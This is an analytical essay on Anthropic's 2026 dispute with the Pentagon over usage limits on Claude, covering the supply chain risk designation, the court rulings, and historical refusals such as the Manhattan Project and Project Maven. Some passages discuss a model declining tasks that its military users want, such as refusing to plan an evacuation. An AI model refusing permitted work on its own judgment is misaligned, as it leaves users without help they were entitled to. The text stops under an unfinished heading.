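The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract wording. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found these emails respectful. Amodei's objections were largely technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

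By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He reasonably worried that a commander in the middle of an operation might not be able to wait for an answer. He later wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain", but Lin found no evidence that it had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy.

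An Anthropic executive's question to Palantir about the Maduro operation of January 3, 2026, added to the distrust. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities or about the legality or morality of the operation. Michael himself wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted the use, and he identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order on January 9. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and newspapers began reporting on the negotiations.

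Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

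Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that he was having it designated a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, though Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Some agencies cut off access to Claude that day.

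The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated March 2, the next working day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to March 5, while the appeals court, according to Bot Mutiny, dates it to March 6. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

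### What each measure takes from a developer

The government used or threatened five measures in these weeks, and a developer that says no loses much more under some than under others.

| Measure | What the developer loses | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declining to buy | Its own contract | Lawful, and Anthropic did not dispute it |
| Excluding it from military systems | Military sales, including those through integrators | In force under one law, set aside under another |
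| Stopping use by all federal agencies | Sales to civilian agencies too | Lin ruled against it |
| Barring contractors from other dealings with it | Private customers that also sell to the Pentagon | Lin ruled against it |
| Using the Defense Production Act | The power to withhold its product | Hegseth only threatened it |

If the government can only decline to buy, both sides lose something when talks fail. Anthropic had some bargaining power then, because the Pentagon already relied on Claude and wanted up to six months to replace it. Exclusion is harsher because a developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms also can't reach military users as a subcontractor to companies such as Palantir.

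The ban on contractors' other dealings went furthest. An aircraft maker that used Claude only for its payroll would have had to choose between Claude and its Pentagon contracts. The threat of such a ban can change a developer's decision even if the ban would be illegal, because lost customers may not come back if a court later strikes it down. Suppose a contract is worth $100 million to a developer, and dropping its limits would cost it $150 million in lost staff and customers. If it risks only the contract, it will refuse, because accepting would leave it $50 million worse off. But if refusing might also cost it $2 billion in other business, it would do better to accept if it saw more than a 2.5% chance of that loss, since 2.5% of $2 billion is $50 million.

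The Defense Production Act would have taken away Anthropic's ability to refuse, rather than making refusal expensive. The law, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. When the government uses it to order a steel mill to supply the army first, it is asking for steel the mill already makes. It's much less clear that the law could make a developer drop its terms of use or train a new model with fewer refusals.

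Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the other implies that it endangers national security. They still made sense together as bargaining tactics. Anthropic had to consider both the consequences of refusing and whether the government would let it refuse at all.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. According to Lawfare, the company therefore had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9, one in the district court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit has sole authority over challenges under the newer law.

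| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost, 2 to 1, on September 25 |

Congress wrote the older law because it feared that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code or faulty parts in military computers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has a broader definition. It refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary", so it can more easily cover a company. Much of the legal dispute concerns whether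 the newer law's "manipulate" is also broader than the older law's "subvert".

On March 26, Lin temporarily barred the government from carrying out the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Judges may therefore be less willing to grant quick relief to a developer that refuses in wartime.

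### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on August 27 that the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The First Amendment protects criticism of the government, including by a contractor. Anthropic had to show its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show it would have done the same without the speech.

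Anthropic's history with the Pentagon supported its case. Its limits had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. Michael then wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was among the reasons its risk level had risen. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology as well as its terms.

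The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. But it also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. Lin's inference is not conclusive, since officials could have read a refusal as a sign that the company might put its own judgment first in other ways. But the inference does weaken the claim that the contract term alone explains what happened.

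Lin also found that Anthropic didn't fit the older law's definition, because it had stated its limits openly and argued for them, while a saboteur hides what it is doing. By then the government was citing its distrust of Anthropic, but Lin wrote that asking questions or insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

The Pentagon also skipped several steps. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the record contains no such discussion. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over this work in a reorganisation, but nobody had changed the rules.

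Lin thought the security reasons were a pretext, and Michael's "very close" email is some of her best evidence. A government can both depend on a supplier and distrust it, so the wish to keep using Claude proves little by itself. It is harder to explain why an official who feared hidden sabotage by a supplier would seek a new contract with it, because no contract wording would prevent sabotage.

The government conceded that no law allowed the ban on contractors' other dealings, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She declined because he had never withdrawn it. She added that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

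Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from whomever it liked. Her ruling protects a developer from some punishments for refusing, but not from losing the Pentagon as a customer.

### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read "supply chain risk" to include the risk that any person might manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. On this reading, Anthropic denies a function to military users whenever it trains a new version of Claude to decline a task they want done. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

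A buyer can have practical reasons to disregard a developer's motive. If a model refuses to plan an evacuation while the enemy is advancing, the soldiers are in the same danger whether its developer was malicious or cautious. A buyer that had to prove bad intent might not be able to act until something had gone wrong.

But the majority's reading is broad. Every leading developer trains its models to decline some requests, so each could be said to manipulate its product in this sense. The secretary would have wide freedom to choose which of them to exclude. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of more uncertainty for contractors.

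Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and Henderson argued that the word should be read in light of those terms. On that reading, it covers only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She had signalled this view at the hearing in May, when she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

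The change from "an adversary" to "any person" gives the majority some support, because it suggests that Congress wanted the 2018 law to reach further than the old one. But the new words widen who might create a risk, not what conduct counts as one. Even on Henderson's reading, "any person" would cover a loyal American engineer who hid a flaw in a missile's software.

Henderson also worried that whichever developer replaced Anthropic would know it had to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The majority answered a related objection by saying that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to study each contractor's use of Claude separately.

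### Whether Anthropic paid for its speech or its refusal

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the wording doesn't explain why they disagreed about free speech, because the First Amendment is the same in both cases. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

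The courts may have differed partly because they were judging different acts. Lin reviewed the two social media posts, which attacked the company's politics, and bans that reached well beyond the military. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is a more natural reason for that exclusion than for stopping a housing agency from using Claude.

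The timing doesn't settle the question either, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government's position in the same public statement. Any punishment that followed was a response to both. A developer that refused quietly and wasn't punished would be good evidence for Lin's view, but the public would probably never hear about it.

They also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Lin held that the company had a right to see and answer the accusations beforehand, especially since it could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it controlled Claude remotely. The D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19 and rejected the company's response on June 3, so the majority saw no harm in the delay. But a developer can lose customers within days,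 long before the Pentagon answers.

### The position in December 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

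The petition was still pending in late November, and it is unclear whether the court has acted on it since. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, so Anthropic can't count on one. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

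The exclusion under the 2018 law stays in force unless a court changes it, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them. The wider bans and the designation under the older law are not in force, so civilian agencies may use Claude, and a defence contractor may use it for unrelated business.

Many contractors may stop using Claude altogether rather than separate their Pentagon work from the rest. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, and 100 of them work on Pentagon systems. It could let the other 900 use Claude, but it would have to keep their code and documents separate and be ready to prove it. Buying one different model for everybody may be cheaper. The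 lawful exclusion can therefore have some of the same effect as the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government could not defend.

The refusal's cost to Anthropic is uncertain. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon award.

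That estimate comes from a company seeking a court's protection, so it may be high. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight, because her order had suspended the measures by then. The measures were in force together for less than four weeks, which is too short to show how they would affect a company over a year.

No court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits, and the government never forced it to. Anthropic therefore kept the part of developer control that the Pentagon wanted it to give up, the power to refuse a use. But it risked far more than the contract by doing so, and it could afford years of litigation. A young company that made most of its money from defence contractors might have gone bankrupt before Lin ruled.

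### Refusing the government in China

A Chinese developer would find it harder to refuse openly. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Companies must also host Communist Party organisations, which lets the party observe their decisions from inside. A developer that objected to a military request could not expect an independent court to overrule the defence ministry or a free press to report its side.

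Public criticism can be risky even on less sensitive subjects. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The regulators had real concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only reason. American officials also had more than one possible motive for punishing Anthropic, but Anthropic could make them produce their documents in court.

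Chinese companies do sometimes resist in private. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to hand over customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn of a similar refusal to the army, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove there are none.

A Chinese company may also be unable to enforce a limit it states publicly. In 2022 Unitree, which makes four-legged robots, and five other robotics companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked very much like one of Unitree's. Unitree describes its robots as civilian products, but an army can buy one and add the rifle itself.

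## Whether one developer's refusal changes what the military gets

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day. A developer considering a refusal has to expect that a competitor may make a similar deal. If the competitor will supply the same thing with fewer limits, refusing may do the developer great harm without protecting anyone.

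### The replacement argument

People in many trades have defended their work by saying that someone worse would do it if they didn't. Applied to a developer, the argument goes like this:

1. The military wants a model and can pay for it, so if one developer refuses, another will supply it.
2. The replacement will come soon and work about as well.
3. The new supplier will be no more careful than the one that refused, and probably less.
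4. The refusal will not change what other companies, lawmakers or the public do.
5. A developer should judge a refusal only by its consequences.
6. The developer should therefore supply the model.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams published a story challenging the idea that only consequences matter. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job researching chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a man who will do it more enthusiastically. If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for his own actions. Someone who agrees with Williams can refuse even while accepting that the refusal would change nothing.

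The argument can also become true because companies believe it. If seven companies would each prefer not to sell a product, but each assumes the other six will, all seven sell it. Each can then point to the others as proof that its refusal would have been useless.

### Four effects of a refusal

A refusal can delay the military, leave it with a better or worse model, change the limits on how it uses the model, and influence other people. Whether a delay matters depends mostly on how long the military needs the model for.

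Suppose an agency wants a model to track the members of a protest movement, and each week of tracking does one unit of harm. If the developer refuses, the agency needs 26 weeks to put a replacement into service. The agency might want to track the protesters only during a ten-week election campaign, or it might plan to track them for ten years. These numbers are assumptions.

| | Ten-week campaign | Ten-year programme |
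| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer supplies the model | 10 | 520 |
| It refuses, and the replacement is equally harmful | 0 | 494 |
| It refuses, and the replacement does 10% more harm a week | 0 | 543 |

The refusal prevents all the harm in the short campaign, even if the replacement supplier would be ten times worse, because the election is over before the replacement is ready. Over ten years, the same delay prevents only 5% of the harm, and a slightly less careful replacement more than cancels that benefit. If the programme lasts *T* weeks, the delay is *d* weeks and the replacement does a fraction *x* more harm each week, refusing reduces the total harm only if *x* is less than *d*/(*T* − *d*). For the ten-year programme, that limit is 26/494, or about 5.3%.

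The table assumes that the agency has no model until the replacement arrives. But a military that already has a copy on an isolated network can keep using it, so the delay may be zero for anything that copy will do. A developer therefore has more power to delay a use before it first delivers a model than afterward.

For someone who opposes the use, a lower-quality replacement can be better or worse than the original model, depending on the errors it makes. A model that overlooks half the protesters does less harm than one that finds them all, but a model that mistakes a school for a barracks does more harm than an accurate one.

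### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, started from a version of the replacement argument. Many of its scientists thought that if they didn't build the bomb, Germany would. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called this fear the main reason American scientists had pushed for the work on such a large scale.

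By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its atomic bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Most of his colleagues stayed, including many who had joined because of the German project. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. *The early days of Pugwash*, in Physics Today, also cites inertia, since people who had come so far wanted to see the result. The project had started because of a belief that someone else would build the bomb, but it continued after that belief turned out to be false.

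Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. He was one physicist in a project that employed more than 100,000 people, and he could not influence the others because he was not allowed to tell them why he was leaving. Security officers had compiled a file wrongly accusing him of being a Soviet spy. They conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

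The scientists who objected in 1945 stayed in their jobs and tried to persuade the government. On June 11, James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory proposed that the United States first show the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on nuclear weapons, and that other countries might catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

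Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. A military censor also replaced the committee's statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a milder phrase about considerations of tactics.

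The government did listen to a panel of senior physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who found "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" of the bomb. The panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in the political problems it raised. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes how the committee that advised on the bomb's use sided with the panel on June 21. Because officials could find scientific support for their plan, they could more easily set aside other scientists' objections.

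The physicist Leo Szilard then tried to bypass the officials with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which had 69 co-signers by July 17, the day after the first test explosion. The signers began by acknowledging that their work had placed atomic bombs "in the hands of the Army". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until August. The Nuclear Museum reports that Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and that it never reached Stimson or President Truman.

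By then the Army had the bombs, the factories and the designs, and the signers could withhold only their future work. A developer that has already delivered its model to a classified network is in much the same position. The signers would have had more power in late 1944, when the bomb was unfinished. If a few dozen leading physicists had left with Rotblat and delayed it by three months, the Army could not have used it before November 1945, when American forces were due to invade Japan. Compton and Franck's committee disagreed about whether that would have saved lives or led to more deaths.

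A developer is in one respect in a stronger position than these scientists, because it can decline to sell a model it owns, as Anthropic can with the next version of Claude. The state owned the atomic bomb from the beginning.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the image recognition. When its role became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," and about a dozen resigned.

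In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that broke international norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The employees had won under favorable conditions. They were hard to replace, the contract was small compared with Google's advertising business, and the government did not punish the company for leaving.

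The Pentagon had nine months' notice and other suppliers, and Maven continued. Palantir took over a central part of the work, and Amazon, Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril were also involved. Maven grew from a tool for labelling video into the software that American commands use for intelligence and targeting. By 2026 Palantir's Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to a Reuters story published by the radio station WDEZ. There is no good public evidence that Google's departure slowed Maven down.

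Google's departure did change who did the work. Palantir and Anduril had set out to serve the military, and people who object to such work are unlikely to apply for jobs there. The Pentagon therefore replaced Google with suppliers whose staff were less likely to protest. This fits the claim that a replacement will be less careful, at least if willingness to object is a sign of care.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. Five months later, the company accepted one of the Pentagon's $200 million awards. The Intercept described the change as part of a wider retreat, since OpenAI had removed its own ban on military use a year earlier. A company can reverse a pledge it made alone whenever its managers change their minds, so a customer that wants the product may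 only have to wait.

### How long it took to replace Claude

OpenAI's agreement of February 27 was so hurried that the company had to amend it within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

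Replacing Claude was slower than signing contracts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving the operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A security contractor told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

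The Pentagon moved off Anthropic's models faster than the contractor predicted. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 10, six and a half months after Hegseth announced the ban and just past the Pentagon's deadline. All the work on Maven had moved "months ago". These figures come from Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to say the replacement was going well.

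In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that installing a different model is simple and takes minutes once security officials have approved it. Rebuilding what people have made with the old model takes much longer. Maven used many prompts and automated workflows that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rewrite parts of its software. Some Pentagon staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others delayed the switch, as did the technology chief of one federal agency, who was betting that Anthropic and the government would settle.

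Users also have to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model makes. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about a somewhat higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Analysts who have used Claude for a year know which of its answers to double-check, but they may keep looking for the same mistakes when its replacement makes different ones. If an analyst catches 90% of a familiar model's errors but only 70% of a new one's, three times as many errors get through, even if both models are equally accurate. The refusal could have made some military work more dangerous for a few months. Kahn's concern is reasonable, but nobody has published error rates from before and after the switch.

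It is hard to tell whether the Pentagon ended up with worse models. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Both could have been right when they spoke, since the companies released new models in between. One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but blamed the limits of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok had only just joined Google's Gemini on the platform, on August 31.

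The military kept using Claude throughout, including in the war with Iran, so the refusal did not reduce what it could already do. The refusal may have delayed the two uses that Anthropic had forbidden. If the Pentagon wanted either use and was obeying the contract, it had to wait, probably for several months, until another model was running on its classified networks. If Pentagon officials were sincere when they said they wanted neither, the refusal caused no delay.

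Michael concluded from the episode that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one model, and said it now wanted several. That will make the next refusal have less effect. A developer that refuses in 2027 will be one of many suppliers on the same networks, and staff may be able to switch to another from a menu.

### Influence on competitors and customers

Anthropic's refusal had a clearer effect on OpenAI than on the technology the Pentagon gets. OpenAI strengthened its contract wording on surveillance only after what Scientific American calls a "massive internal and public backlash". Few people would have read OpenAI's contract terms so closely if Anthropic had not just lost its own contract over the same issue. The effect did not extend to Google, which agreed to any lawful use in April with no known limit of this kind.

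Other developers could also see that refusing attracts customers. Fortune (2026), citing the company's figures, reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and that it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. If seven million people joined that week and 3% of them went on to pay $20 a month, they would bring in about $50 million a year, far less than the billions that Anthropic told a court it might lose.

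By contrast, ten defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had begun replacing Claude in their military work within days of the ban, according to Capital Brief. A developer would learn from this that the public may reward a refusal, but business customers with Pentagon contracts will leave quickly.

### Refusing together

The replacement argument would fail if every capable developer refused the same use, but this is unlikely to happen by chance. If the seven companies that signed in May had each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance of all seven refusing would have been less than 1%. Open-weight models make a complete refusal harder still, since nobody can withhold them.

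AI companies have not coordinated their limits on military use, but some of their employees have tried to. In late February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to hold the same two limits as Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. Google's managers signed with the Pentagon anyway two months later. The 2018 protest had succeeded against one small contract, when Google could leave with few consequences. By 2026, Google's managers had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from its business customers.

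The companies could agree on shared limits, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. The court treated the boycott as price-fixing, even though the lawyers said they were defending the right to a fair trial. In 1978 it had also rejected a claim by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

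A court might judge an agreement not to sell models for mass surveillance less harshly than an agreement on prices, because it would concern how customers use the product. The Supreme Court has also protected some political boycotts, such as one that Black residents of a Mississippi county organised against white merchants in the 1960s. But those residents were customers with no business interest of their own, whereas developers compete with one another. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, so the government that wanted the model could also sue the companies for jointly withholding it, and even a weak case would take years to defend.

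There are safer ways to reach the same limits. Each developer can announce its own policy without consulting the others, and companies may lobby Congress together for a law that binds them all. The Pentagon could also put one set of limits in every contract. In February, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had accepted, but the known terms of the Google and xAI agreements suggest that the Pentagon didn't do so.

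### Supplying in order to keep influence

A developer can instead accept the contract and try to improve what the military does from the inside. A supplier can explain its model's weaknesses, train users and argue for better rules, none of which a company can do once it has withdrawn.

Under the July 2025 contracts, all four developers were to advise the Pentagon on adopting AI and send engineers and policy experts to simulate crises with its staff. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that the companies were far more closely involved in military AI than people had understood, which casts doubt on the limits they say they set.

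But access doesn't show that a supplier has influence. Better evidence would be a decision that the Pentagon changed because a supplier asked, and there are few public examples. The four developers had held these contracts for six months when Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order. They didn't prevent the order, though they may have prevented something worse in private.

The best example of influence is OpenAI's wording on surveillance. In March, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI close to one it had just rejected from Anthropic, and only a company that was still negotiating could have obtained it. But OpenAI asked for the change because of a public outcry that Anthropic's refusal had helped to cause, so the result may have required both Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's willingness to keep negotiating.

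The physicists who advised the government in 1945 fared only slightly better than Franck's committee, which got nothing it asked for. They supported using the bomb but wanted the United States to tell its allies first. The committee they advised settled for having Truman mention to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, that a new kind of weapon was coming.

A supplier's influence also depends on how hard the supplier is to replace. Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk in May, but he described its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, as "a separate national security moment". That spring Amodei met senior officials at the White House to discuss the model, and Trump said Anthropic was "shaping up". Anthropic had already lost its contract, but it got the meeting because it had a model the government couldn't easily buy elsewhere. A developer whose model is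 no better than six others on the same network has much less to bargain with, even if it has never refused anything.

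## Whether a private company should hold this control

A developer that is hard to replace can influence how a military uses its model. The main objection to this influence is that nobody elected the developer. But a government that decides alone may break the law, and the machines it buys may be less likely to refuse an order than the soldiers they replace. The kind of control also matters, because a company that declines a contract does far less harm to an army than one that stops a model during a battle.

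### Who answers for a war

Voters can remove a president who fights a bad war and Congress can refuse to fund it, but neither can remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, bases its argument on this difference. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, adds that a company can't market itself as indispensable to the country's future and then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

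If a developer refuses the Pentagon before anything has been built on its model, the refusal causes little disruption. But once thousands of analysts rely on the model, a developer that adds a new restriction can win concessions that no voter approved.

In 2026, however, it was the Pentagon that wanted new terms. Brianna Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Trump administration had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the contract in July 2025. A government that leases a base abroad accepts the host's conditions without giving up its authority over the war, and it can leave if they no longer suit it. Judge Lin gave the Pentagon a similar answer in March, writing that if it was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as The Daily Beast reported.

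Elections also do little to restrain what governments do in secret. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, recall in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) that a law passed after the September 11 attacks let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials secretly interpreted that word to cover records of nearly every phone call made in the United States. Government lawyers also approved the CIA's torture programme in secret memos that the public saw only years later, so voters could not punish either decision when it was made.

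None of this makes companies accountable. Customers and investors can leave Anthropic, but a soldier whose request Claude refuses has no say in the company's policies. Rosen concludes that contracts can't replace public rules, and notes that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, privately and without Congress. The lack of accountability is therefore an objection to secret deals that drop a limit, as well as to limits chosen by a few executives.

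### A tool that may stop

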